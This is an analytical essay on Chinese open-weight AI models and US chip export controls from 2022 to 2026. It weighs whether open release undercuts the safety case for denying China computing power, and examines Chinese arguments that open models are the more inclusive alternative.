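# Chinese open-weight AI models as an answer to US chip controls

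## Open weights, chip controls and the argument that denial buys time

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Since then, Chinese companies have become leading publishers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The best known are DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, and GLM from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

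American officials defend the chip controls mainly on national security grounds. Some people who fear what advanced AI might do also support the controls because they think limiting China's computing power gives people more time to make the technology safe. Chinese officials, scholars, state media and company founders reply that Chinese developers keep releasing models despite the controls, and that a model anyone can download serves the world better than one an American company rents out. Specialists had argued about this for some time before DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made the dispute public.

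### What a downloader gets

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights (or parameters) are the numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. The developer finds these numbers through training, which automatically adjusts them using trillions of words of text. The trained weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with the files and a suitable computer can run the model.

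The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps the model's files. Customers send requests to the developer's servers through an app or an application programming interface (API), so the developer can watch what they do and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files. Many researchers insist that a fully open-source model must also come with its training data and training code. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of the Chinese models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) call this level of openness uncommon. In public debate, "open source" often refers to models that are only open-weight.

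Anyone who downloads the model can run it on private machines with no connection to the developer, which keeps their data in-house. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples at a small fraction of the original cost, and publish the altered version. Fine-tuning may improve the model's Swahili or remove its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. The developer sees none of this and cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

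The files do not, however, show what text the model learned from. Nor do they let anyone repeat the training, or supply the next version, which the developer may choose to keep closed. Licences add legal limits, though Chinese developers have been loosening theirs. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model in December 2024, then released R1 a month later under the MIT License, which permits almost anything. (A licence only restrains people who care about licences.)

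### Making a model and running it

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to produce a model's weights. Inference compute is the computing power needed to run the finished model. In the usual notation, N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. As a rule of thumb, running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6ND FLOP in total, because for each token the computer runs the model once, which takes 2N, and then works backwards through it to adjust the weights, which takes roughly another 4N.

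DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, gives figures for comparing training and inference compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each token the finished model processes takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so inference overtakes training after about 44 trillion tokens, three times the length of the training text. A company serving hundreds of millions of people can reach that total, but no single user comes close.

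Running an open-weight model takes far less hardware than training one. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. Holding a copy of it at one byte per parameter takes 671 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so five H200s can hold the model, with a little memory left to run it. A university or a mid-sized company can buy or rent a server of that kind, but very few could assemble the cluster or the team that produced the weights.

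### The chip controls, 2022 to 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad chip controls. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (Gibson Dunn, 2025) describes a strategy of chokepoints, in which BIS required licences for the parts of the supply chain where the United States and its allies held a large lead (chips, the machines that make them, the components of those machines, and software). BIS gave as a leading reason China's use of AI for military modernisation and surveillance, which is a different aim from buying time for safety research.

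Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market. BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023, with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20. In December 2024 BIS tightened the controls again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The new rule extended US jurisdiction to more chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which the leading AI chips need.

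The Biden administration proposed its last and widest AI export controls in January 2025, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with generous exceptions for 18 allies, caps for most other countries, and a continued near-ban for China, Russia and some twenty more. Exporters would also have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of any closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, about thirty times the compute used to train V3. Published weights were exempt. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published model, so the threshold would have risen automatically as more advanced models were published.

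On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the new administration announced the rule's withdrawal in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, removing the control on weights along with the country tiers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

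Washington has gone back and forth on chip sales to China. It halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and let them resume that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS put this into effect with a rule in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. BIS now judges applications to export these chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Exporters must certify, among other things, that shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. Eligible chips that pass through the United States on the way to China also face a 25 per cent tariff, as the Financial Express notes in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

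In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences but H200 deliveries were still negligible. Sales then picked up. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H20 and H200, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips, but gave no reason. By then, around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports, though several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

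At the start of December 2026, American policy allows licensed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia has stopped making the chips. The Chinese government would also be partly responsible for any shortage of H200s at a Beijing laboratory this winter, which makes the effect of the American controls harder to measure.

Renting chips is now harder too. In mid-November BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access, the use of chips in somebody else's data centre. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the amount at about 750 H100s or H200s; the stock in Hong Kong is 800 times that.

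It is too early to say whether the rule will be effective. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS used to advise that export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, and a bill to extend its powers has not become law.

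### The safety case for denial

The argument that these controls buy time for safety has four premises:

1. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of advanced chips.
2. Withholding those chips delays Chinese developers.
3. The delay gives others time to make advanced AI safe.
4. They use that time well.

If all four hold, keeping China short of computing power (compute denial) lowers the risk that advanced AI ends in disaster. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment would slow them for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully while staying ahead.

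BIS has made parts of the same argument. It treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, which is close to premise 1. According to Gibson Dunn, it set some of the AI Diffusion rule's caps for middle-tier countries so that their data centres would stay about 12 months or one chip generation behind what the most advanced models require. BIS was concerned not only about rival armies but also that AI models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it cited the risks of "unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models".

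Trump has dropped the rule but kept the idea of a lag. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he suggested in November that China might buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

The value of a twelve-month lag depends on how people use it. Premise 3 assumes that more time helps safety research and that about a year is enough to matter. Premise 4 concerns how American companies and the American government act, and no chip rule can guarantee that it holds. Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, nobody is safer if the leading laboratories use the extra time to build stronger systems faster.

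### Where open release enters

The Chinese models bear most directly on premise 2. If Chinese developers keep publishing models close to the best American ones, either the delay is short or the controls are causing little of it. Meinhardt and colleagues looked at Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on competing models' answers, on 4 December 2025. Chinese models shared first place with the leading American closed models, and 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model. These results are only suggestive, because the same researchers warn that developers can game such rankings, and a good Chinese model does not show how good it would have been, or how much sooner it would have come, with unlimited chips.

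Chip controls also cannot stop model weights from crossing borders. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. Downloading it gave them the product of Meta's training compute.

The premises also concern only who can build an advanced system, not who can run a capability once it exists. The builder of a closed model decides who can run it and can change that decision later, but anyone with a suitable server can run published weights. All four premises could therefore be true of Chinese developers while a model published in China, America or France still gave a dangerous capability to the amateurs BIS was worried about. Defenders of the controls have replies to both points, but the gap is real, and BIS had already allowed for it in the AI Diffusion rule. Under the rule's wording, a Chinese release would have counted as a published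 model like any other, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could have raised the threshold at which Washington controlled American closed weights.

### Three things denial might delay

"Delay" in premise 2 can mean several things, and the controls may achieve one without the others.

Denying China advanced chips might delay a Chinese developer in training a model as capable as the best in the world. The delay depends on the developer's access to large clusters, in China or rented abroad, and on how efficiently it uses them.

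Denying China chips might also limit how many people, companies and military units there can use advanced models at once, and how heavily. This depends on China's total inference compute, because a country can own a frontier model and still lack the chips to run it widely.

Denial might also delay the date when people outside the leading companies can run a model with a given capability themselves. That date depends mostly on the release lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. A developer in any country can end that lag by publishing the weights of a model that has the capability.

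Lengthening one of these delays can shorten another. A Chinese company with too few chips to serve foreign customers has a reason to publish its weights and let them find their own hardware. Slower deployment in China then means faster access elsewhere. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, foreign access would slow, but their training would continue as before. Foreign users also need hardware, and the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned. A Brazilian firm can download a large Qwen model today but may have to wait for a licence to import the chips to run it.

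The most important delay depends on the danger. If the concern is that a Chinese laboratory will lose control of a frontier system, delaying training matters most. If it is the Chinese army's use of AI, delaying deployment matters too. If it is an amateur using AI to cause harm with a pathogen, delaying access matters most, and Alibaba's decision about what to publish is more important than a chip sale to Alibaba.

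## The Chinese case that open release defeats chip controls

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is the person most often quoted in support of this argument. Before R1, he said that he meant to publish his models and that he could not get the chips he wanted, but he never said that publishing made up for the missing chips. Others drew that conclusion after R1, and some of them used it to advise Beijing.

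### Liang's interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang came to AI from finance. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, trades by computer model, and in 2021, before the first US controls, it built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Yu (2023) interviewed him for *The Madness of High-Flyer* in May 2023, the month High-Flyer named its new AI company DeepSeek. Yu cites a count that no more than five companies in China had that many chips. DeepSeek had no large model to sell yet, but Liang already planned to publish most of its training results. He wanted even makers of small apps to be able to afford a large model, and he disliked the prospect of a few companies monopolising the technology. He said big companies might tie their models to their own platforms, while "ours are open".

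He spoke to the same Chinese outlet again in July 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation titled *Deepseek*. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released V2, a model so cheap to run that it set off a price war among Chinese developers. Part of the saving came from a technique called multi-head latent attention. A language model generating text has to keep intermediate results for every earlier token in memory. DeepSeek's technique compressed these results to between 5 and 13 per cent of their usual size, so one chip could serve more people.

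The interviewer asked why Liang would publish an invention that competitors could copy. He answered that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology moves this fast, that DeepSeek's real advantage was its staff, and that the company lost nothing by publishing. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earned DeepSeek respect. He promised that DeepSeek would not become closed-source.

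Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said the company had the money, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He guessed that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to weaker model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. He hoped that research would close the gap. He thought Chinese chips struggled because they lacked a community of engineers like the one around Nvidia.

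In both interviews Liang spoke for a private company that his own fund paid for. The state has since taken a small stake through a national AI investment fund. According to Sinocism (2026), DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2026, including 20 billion from Liang himself and 1 billion from the state fund. In July a transcript of his May meeting with the investors leaked. In the translation by The Low Down (2026), he says the company has to earn its living because the government "won't give me a single cent". Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and the copies have odd passages. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, points to one in which Liang seems to describe *not* open-sourcing as a concession, the reverse of what he says elsewhere in the meeting.

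### R1 and the commentators

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* reports the company's claim that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and reasoning tests. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day, which Meinhardt and colleagues call the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

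DeepSeek's famous cost figures only partly support the conclusion many people drew, that a clever laboratory could manage without huge numbers of chips. DeepSeek put the training cost of V3 at $5.58 million by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and acknowledged in its technical report that this left out earlier research and experiments. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a study of Chinese motives from the Takshashila Institution in India, gives a smaller figure of $294,000 for R1, but this covers only the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek probably also owned far more chips than those training runs used. ChinaTalk reports a guess by the analyst Dylan Patel that it had more than 50,000 from Nvidia's Hopper generation.

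In a March 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Qi Dapeng argued that DeepSeek had shown "compute supremacy" to be a myth, that most of the world had welcomed its models, and that American attempts at containment would spur Chinese innovation and isolate the United States. Qi, a professor at the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army, had just been a visiting fellow at RSIS. He was not writing as a spokesman, but a professor at a military university would be unlikely to publish something abroad that his employers rejected.

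His evidence is weak. He gives no source for the praise he attributes to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the political scientist Joseph Nye, and he supports his forecast with answers from the chatbot Grok 3. He also quotes Liang saying that AI should not be "a sceptre of power", but the line appears in neither translated interview. According to Asia Business Daily's *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*, those were the only two media interviews Liang had given as of the end of January 2025.

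Liu Shaoshan's June 2025 essay is much more careful. Liu founded the robotics company PerceptIn and directs a centre for embodied AI (AI that controls robots and vehicles) at a research institute in Shenzhen. The Chinese government has recognised him as a "high-level overseas talent", but he wrote to advise Beijing and had no authority to announce its policy. *China's AI Gambit*, as ChinaTalk titled the English version, argues that American tariffs and export controls have given Chinese AI an opening abroad. Liu thinks countries now compete over whose technology the rest of the world adopts.

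Liu wants China to do with AI what the United States did with TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. The US Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP in the 1970s and 1980s. Berkeley put working code for it into its freely available operating system, researchers elsewhere adopted it, and American engineers ran the bodies that decided how the rules would change.

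### How release is supposed to get round the controls

None of these men lays out the whole mechanism, but their claims fit together, and each part depends on a different assumption.

The case begins with the hardware that foreign users supply. If people outside China run V3 on their own machines and process a trillion tokens a day, at 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token, they need 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP a day. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's H800, does about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day, so the work would occupy about 2,100 chips. That is roughly the size of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3, but the foreign users or their suppliers have bought these chips and pay for the electricity. DeepSeek saves chips only if it would otherwise have served those users itself. A German hospital that would never have sent its records to a server in Hangzhou, for example,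 would not have used DeepSeek's chips anyway.

Outside developers also adapt the models, find faults in them and build products on them. Liu expects developers who can test a model in local conditions to form a community around it. Chinese laboratories also learn from one another's releases, so they do not have to repeat each other's experiments. Kotasthane and colleagues quote Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, who compares this to a study group. They also report a more sceptical view from Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. In August 2025, after his company had released Kimi K2, Yang said that publishing the weights does not help improve the base model. He thought it did help find customers, such as a start-up that trains a specialised legal agent on top of K2. Yang has less reason than most to play down the benefits of openness, so his doubt deserves some weight.

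Adoption is then supposed to turn Chinese technical choices into standards. Liu borrows a theory from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who divided people by how soon they take up an invention. The first users want the best performance, and a slightly larger group wants something it can try, which open release provides. The cautious majority waits for a standard. China has little power in the formal bodies that set standards. Liu notes that Chinese experts lead only one of the five working groups on the main international AI committee. He proposes to bypass these bodies through what he calls "code-as-standard". Chinese developers would publish working code with their own formats and interfaces built in, and whoever used the code would adopt the standard.

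The comparison with TCP/IP is weakest here. Computers on a network must follow the same rules to communicate at all, and Liu himself recounts how the Defense Department forced the switch to TCP/IP by cutting off every machine on its network that had not adopted it by 1 January 1983. Beijing has no such power over a software company in Jakarta, and two companies can do business with each other while using different language models. Changing models takes some work, but Kotasthane and colleagues judge that the effort is not yet enough to keep business customers who have other reasons to leave.

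Finally, the models are supposed to create demand for Chinese chips. Liu wants Chinese standards to spread abroad with Chinese hardware. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that DeepSeek buys Huawei's chips mainly to support a domestic hardware industry. Once DeepSeek has adapted a popular model to Huawei's Ascend chips, the argument goes, foreign data centres can consider buying them. More sales would pay for better chips, and more engineers would write software for them. Huawei would gradually gain the community that Liang complained in 2024 was missing. The American licensing rule of November 2026 could help by making Nvidia's chips harder to buy in countries such as Indonesia and Brazil.

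But open weights also run on Nvidia's chips, so users don't have to buy Huawei's. Liang's reported remarks in the leaked meeting don't help sell Huawei's chips either. He said that larger Chinese internet companies needed them more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

### Irreversibility and the "chilling effect"

On 1 September 2026 Global Times (2026), a newspaper in the Communist Party's People's Daily group, published the version of the argument that relies most on the permanence of published weights. Chen Jing, vice-president of the Society for the Study of Technological and Strategic Trends, a think tank, told the paper that open source is "decentralized, irreversible and broadly accessible" and concluded that hard sanctions could not work. Wang Shouyang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and his team members Huang Difang and Liu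 Meng said that once the weights are out, people copy them, fine-tune them and run them locally, and that the models would go on circulating even if Washington stopped some websites from hosting them. All four gave their views as scholars, but the paper is a state mouthpiece and the views it prints are usually politically acceptable in Beijing.

Wang's team also claimed that the United States, unable to enforce a ban, is instead trying to create a "chilling effect" by using security warnings, hostile publicity and hints of future regulation to make companies afraid to use Chinese models. The paper has some evidence for this. It quotes an Axios report in which an unnamed source described a push to highlight the models' possible security flaws, and a post in which Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, recommended creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around them.

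These quotations show that some Americans favour such a campaign, but not that the security findings are false. Global Times treats a cybersecurity company's claim that Kimi K3 bypassed safeguards in a test as part of the campaign, but such a claim can be both useful to Washington and correct. The only way to find out whether it is correct is to test the model.

Qi had argued against limits on chips, but by September 2026 Chen was talking about limits on models. His point about irreversibility applies only to models, because customs officers can stop a crate of processors at a port but can't stop a file that is already on thousands of hard drives around the world. Someone can therefore accept everything Chen says about banning models and still think chip controls work.

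The fear of a chilling effect is also hard to reconcile with the claim of irreversibility. If warnings can persuade American companies to stop using Chinese models, then adoption is reversible, and adoption is what is supposed to produce the standards and the demand for Chinese chips. Access to the models already published is permanent, which matters a great deal if one of them is dangerous but less if the aim is to make the world depend on Chinese technology.

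### Whether the controls caused the openness

A popular explanation is that Chinese developers publish their weights because US controls have left them with too few chips to run their models for users worldwide themselves. If so, the controls caused the spread of Chinese models that now worries the US government.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation, citing reports of idle computing capacity at Chinese cloud providers and noting that the companies with the most chips are not the ones that keep their models closed. Alibaba has the largest cloud business in China and has published more than anyone else, while smaller start-ups with fewer chips often tried to sell access first. Meta published Llama although no export control restricted its chip purchases.

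Idle data centres are weaker evidence for the Chinese case than its proponents suggest. A province can have a half-empty data centre full of older chips while a laboratory in Beijing cannot find enough good ones to run a very large model quickly. The proponents accept that Chinese companies have trouble matching the huge number of chips that American companies use to serve their users. The comparison between companies is better evidence, but Alibaba has an extra reason to publish its models, because it rents out computers and DeepSeek and Moonshot do not. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open models increase demand for AI and that the company expects to meet much of that demand through its cloud. A chip shortage could still matter to a start-up with no cloud business.

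DeepSeek published V2 eight months before R1, so R1's success cannot be why it began publishing. But V2 came out a year and a half after the first controls, so its release cannot show what DeepSeek would have done without them. GLM-130B is a more useful case because it predates the controls. Zhipu and Tsinghua University were already offering researchers its weights in August 2022, two months before Washington announced the first controls. Liang's plans are also hard to explain by a shortage of chips for serving customers. When he told Yu in May 2023 that he would publish, DeepSeek had no customers, and High-Flyer had one of the largest collections of AI chips in China.

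Being behind the leaders better explains why Chinese companies release their models openly. In March 2024, while Kimi was still closed, Yang said that if he had the leading model it would probably be irrational to publish it, and that "it's the laggards who might do that". The following year his company published K2. Asked then whether openness was a belief or a market manoeuvre, he said it was a mixture. Kai-Fu Lee says that Chinese companies cannot win with closed models and therefore share. Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist and former member of OpenAI's board, similarly told Hult (2025) that companies at the very top do not want to give away their main asset, but that for those slightly behind, an open model can "buy a lot of goodwill". Chinese companies have an additional reason to publish weights, because many foreign customers would hesitate to send confidential data to a server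 in China, and with open weights they do not have to.

Liang gave similar reasons in 2023 and 2024, before openness had made DeepSeek famous, which is some evidence that he means them, even though founders have an obvious interest in describing their strategy as idealism. In a passage from the leaked 2026 transcript, quoted in kuber.studio's *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, he adds the practical reason that open source and low prices give his employees a sense of accomplishment and hold the organisation together. This is plausible, since a laboratory that competes with ByteDance for young researchers could reasonably give up some revenue for that.

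The controls may still encourage open release indirectly. If they keep Chinese developers behind, they also prolong the period in which giving models away makes commercial sense. They may also have affected what Chinese companies publish. Kotasthane and colleagues think the shortage of good chips pushed DeepSeek towards designs that need less computing power, and people are more likely to download a model they can afford to run. The evidence for this is mixed, since Liang traced DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention to a young researcher who had been studying trends in the field and decided to try an alternative.

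The controls probably strengthened a practice of open release that had other causes. Alibaba and DeepSeek would have little reason to stop publishing their models if the controls were lifted, but they might have one if they gained a clear lead over US developers.

### Whether denial fails if capability spreads

Publishing a model can free some of a developer's chips for training and experiments if foreign users run the model on their own hardware. Suppose a hypothetical company has 20,000 chips and uses 12,000 of them to serve customers. If half of that work moves to other people's machines, the company has 14,000 chips for training instead of 8,000. That would be a large gain, but the company still can't train with more chips than it has in total, and the controls are meant to limit that total. A rival with 100,000 chips for training would still have about seven times as many.

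The gain from outside improvements has a similar limit. Publishing a better method may let Chinese laboratories train a stronger model with the same chips, which in Liang's terms helps to close the fourfold gap. But American laboratories read the same papers. If a method halves the computing power everyone needs to train a model, the company with seven times the chips can still do seven times as much training. Chinese developers gain ground only where the Americans already knew the method or cannot use it.

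DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the October 2022 export limits. The US banned their sale to China a year later. R1 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the controls was too loose. Commentators often treat it as settling whether open release defeats chip controls, but it cannot show how well DeepSeek would have done without those chips.

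Chinese developers' own statements do not suggest that chip controls have failed. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that in the leaked meeting Liang named computing power as the one thing keeping Chinese laboratories from catching up with the Americans. He was asking investors for money, which gave him some reason to stress what he lacked, but he had told Yu's outlet much the same two years earlier. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates a state television discussion about how Chinese models had become a foundation for AI worldwide. Even there, the company founder Wang Qian listed computing power and semiconductors among the remaining gaps.

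Liu's plan also depends on overcoming the chip controls that it is supposed to avoid. In his first step, Chinese models must match the best American ones, because the earliest users will not accept anything less. They will also expect a new model every few months. A developer in Nairobi can keep using R1, but by now she will want something better, and somebody has to train it. If the controls do slow training, Chinese models will gradually become less attractive, however many people have copies of the old ones.

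How much this matters depends on what Washington wants from the controls. Liu quotes Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who told a Senate committee in May 2025 that the race would go to the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely. If Washington's aim is wide adoption of American technology, free and capable Chinese models are a serious challenge to it, and chip controls may be the wrong tool. The safety case for denying China chips rests mainly on delaying a Chinese laboratory's ability to train the world's most advanced system, and the spread of published models is much weaker evidence of that ability.

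Only the demand for Chinese chips could eventually raise C itself. ChinaTalk reports that Liang expects Nvidia's advantage to erode and is cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's hardware, and Liu thought in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers were catching up quickly. At present, performance and manufacturing hold these chipmakers back more than demand does. Kotasthane and colleagues put Huawei's Ascend at about 60 per cent of the Nvidia H100's performance in running models, and repeat rumours that only about 30 per cent of the most advanced chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, are usable. A million new Qwen users in Indonesia and Brazil would give Huawei a larger market, but SMIC would still have to make the chips without the best foreign machines.

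## The Chinese case that open models are the inclusive alternative

Someone who thinks the chip controls work can still believe that Chinese open-weight models serve most of the world better than American closed ones. This argument is about access: who can afford advanced AI, who can adapt it to their own needs, and who can take it away from them. Xi Jinping backs this argument, while the commentators who say that openness has beaten the controls mostly speak only for themselves.

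### Two versions from 2025

*DeepSeek reflects China's vision for inclusive growth* (Zhang, 2025) appeared in the state-run China Daily four months after R1 came out. Zhang Weiwei works at the China Institute of International Studies, the Foreign Ministry's think tank. Zhang argued that DeepSeek had eased a common fear in developing countries, that AI costs so much to build that a few companies will monopolise it, by building R1 cheaply and letting anyone use, modify or sell it. The company had also published much of the software it used to train and run its models efficiently, which Zhang thought could help countries that want AI of their own. In Zhang's view, this would make AI "not a privilege of a few but a shared resource for all".

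Zhang compared DeepSeek with Huawei and the Chinese makers of wind and solar equipment, which had also made expensive technology cheap. The Huawei comparison also supports critics of Chinese AI, because countries that bought Huawei's 5G networks then relied on the company for parts and updates, and the critics fear much the same dependence on Chinese AI. Zhang also oversimplified the American approach by describing Google as turning to closed models, when Google had been publishing the weights of its smaller Gemma models since early 2024.

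ChinAI's *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?* introduces a translation of an editorial from Beijing Cultural Review, an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals. The review's editors accuse Silicon Valley investors such as Peter Thiel of playing up rivalry with China to protect their own position, and of promoting new technology "with little regard for the broader welfare of humanity". They see DeepSeek as strong evidence that innovation does not depend on how much money is behind it. Schools, hospitals and factories can run its models cheaply on their own machines, which the editors say also eases worries about privacy. They fear that automation for profit will erode work and social ties, and hope that "collective action under socialism" can protect both.

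Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who runs ChinAI, thinks some of the editorial's comparisons are too crude. DeepSeek's origins in a hedge fund also make it an unlikely champion of socialism. Nor do published weights protect jobs, since a call centre can replace its staff with a free model at least as easily as with a rented one.

### Oil, water and the Shanghai conference

By 2026 the argument was a regular theme in People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. One of its columns from early June, published in English as *China committed to open-source development for greater innovation, shared gains* (2026), warned that AI should not become "a game for rich countries and rich people" and noted that China's new five-year plan included support for open-source systems.

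On 14 July, three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, the People's Daily contrasted two ways of thinking about AI. *Chinese newspaper People's Daily warns against 'Iron Curtain' in world AI*, a Bloomberg story in the Straits Times that misprints the month as June, summarises the argument. In its summary, countries with an "oil mindset" treat data and computing power as scarce, put up barriers and compete unnecessarily, while those that take the "water" approach share resources for the common good. The People's Daily warned of an "AI Iron Curtain" and of a widening gap in data centres and talent between the global north and south. That day's People's Daily commentary, as translated by Sinocism, expresses the hope that the fruits of AI will reach all countries "more fully and more equitably".

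The comparison to water fits model weights much better than computing power. Weights are even easier to share than water, since a developer in Lagos can copy Qwen without leaving less of it for anyone else. Computing power is scarce. A chip that is busy processing requests from Jakarta cannot process requests from Nairobi at the same time, and Chinese founders complain about the shortage as much as anyone. People's Daily can fairly accuse Washington of making chips scarcer for China, but a greater willingness to share would not make them abundant.

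Xi (2026) used milder language in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also called for AI to stay under human control, and for poorer countries to get help so that AI would not create a "new historical injustice".

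Xi then said that over the next five years China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, and provide an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these promises commits Chinese companies to publishing their best models, so Beijing could keep every promise even if Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot closed all their models.

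The day before the speech, China launched the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Reuters reported 29 member countries in *Xi pitches China as leader of a new global artificial intelligence order*. By September, about 40 states, including Russia, had signed the founding agreement, according to China's ambassador to Moscow in Argumenty i Fakty's *Открыто и совместно. Только так можно использовать ИИ ради общего блага* ("Openly and together").

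The most detailed account of what "open" means to its Chinese advocates comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Its essay from the conference, which the Hong Kong news site HK01 reprinted as *中國AI的開放邏輯* (2026) ("The open logic of Chinese AI"), extends openness from models to applications, training data and international rules. The essay emphasizes the wording of a Chinese action plan, which refers to "connecting" computing power and "jointly building" rules where others might have written "exporting".

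The essay is strongest on data. It argues that if the leading AI countries alone decide what counts as good training text, they may discard oral traditions, local knowledge and small languages as noise, and that even an attempt to correct bias can add a new one if a single civilisation defines what bias is. China's answer is to build multilingual text collections with other countries. The problem is real, because a model trained on very little Burmese will write it badly wherever its developer is based.

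The essay's examples of openness in practice are weaker. They include GeoGPT, a geoscience model with 55,000 users in 145 countries; rubber processors in Malaysia who use a small Chinese model; and a Chinese "digital brain" for Chile's power grid. These examples show that people abroad use Chinese AI, but not that they can download it, alter it or keep using it without the supplier, which is what matters for a power grid.

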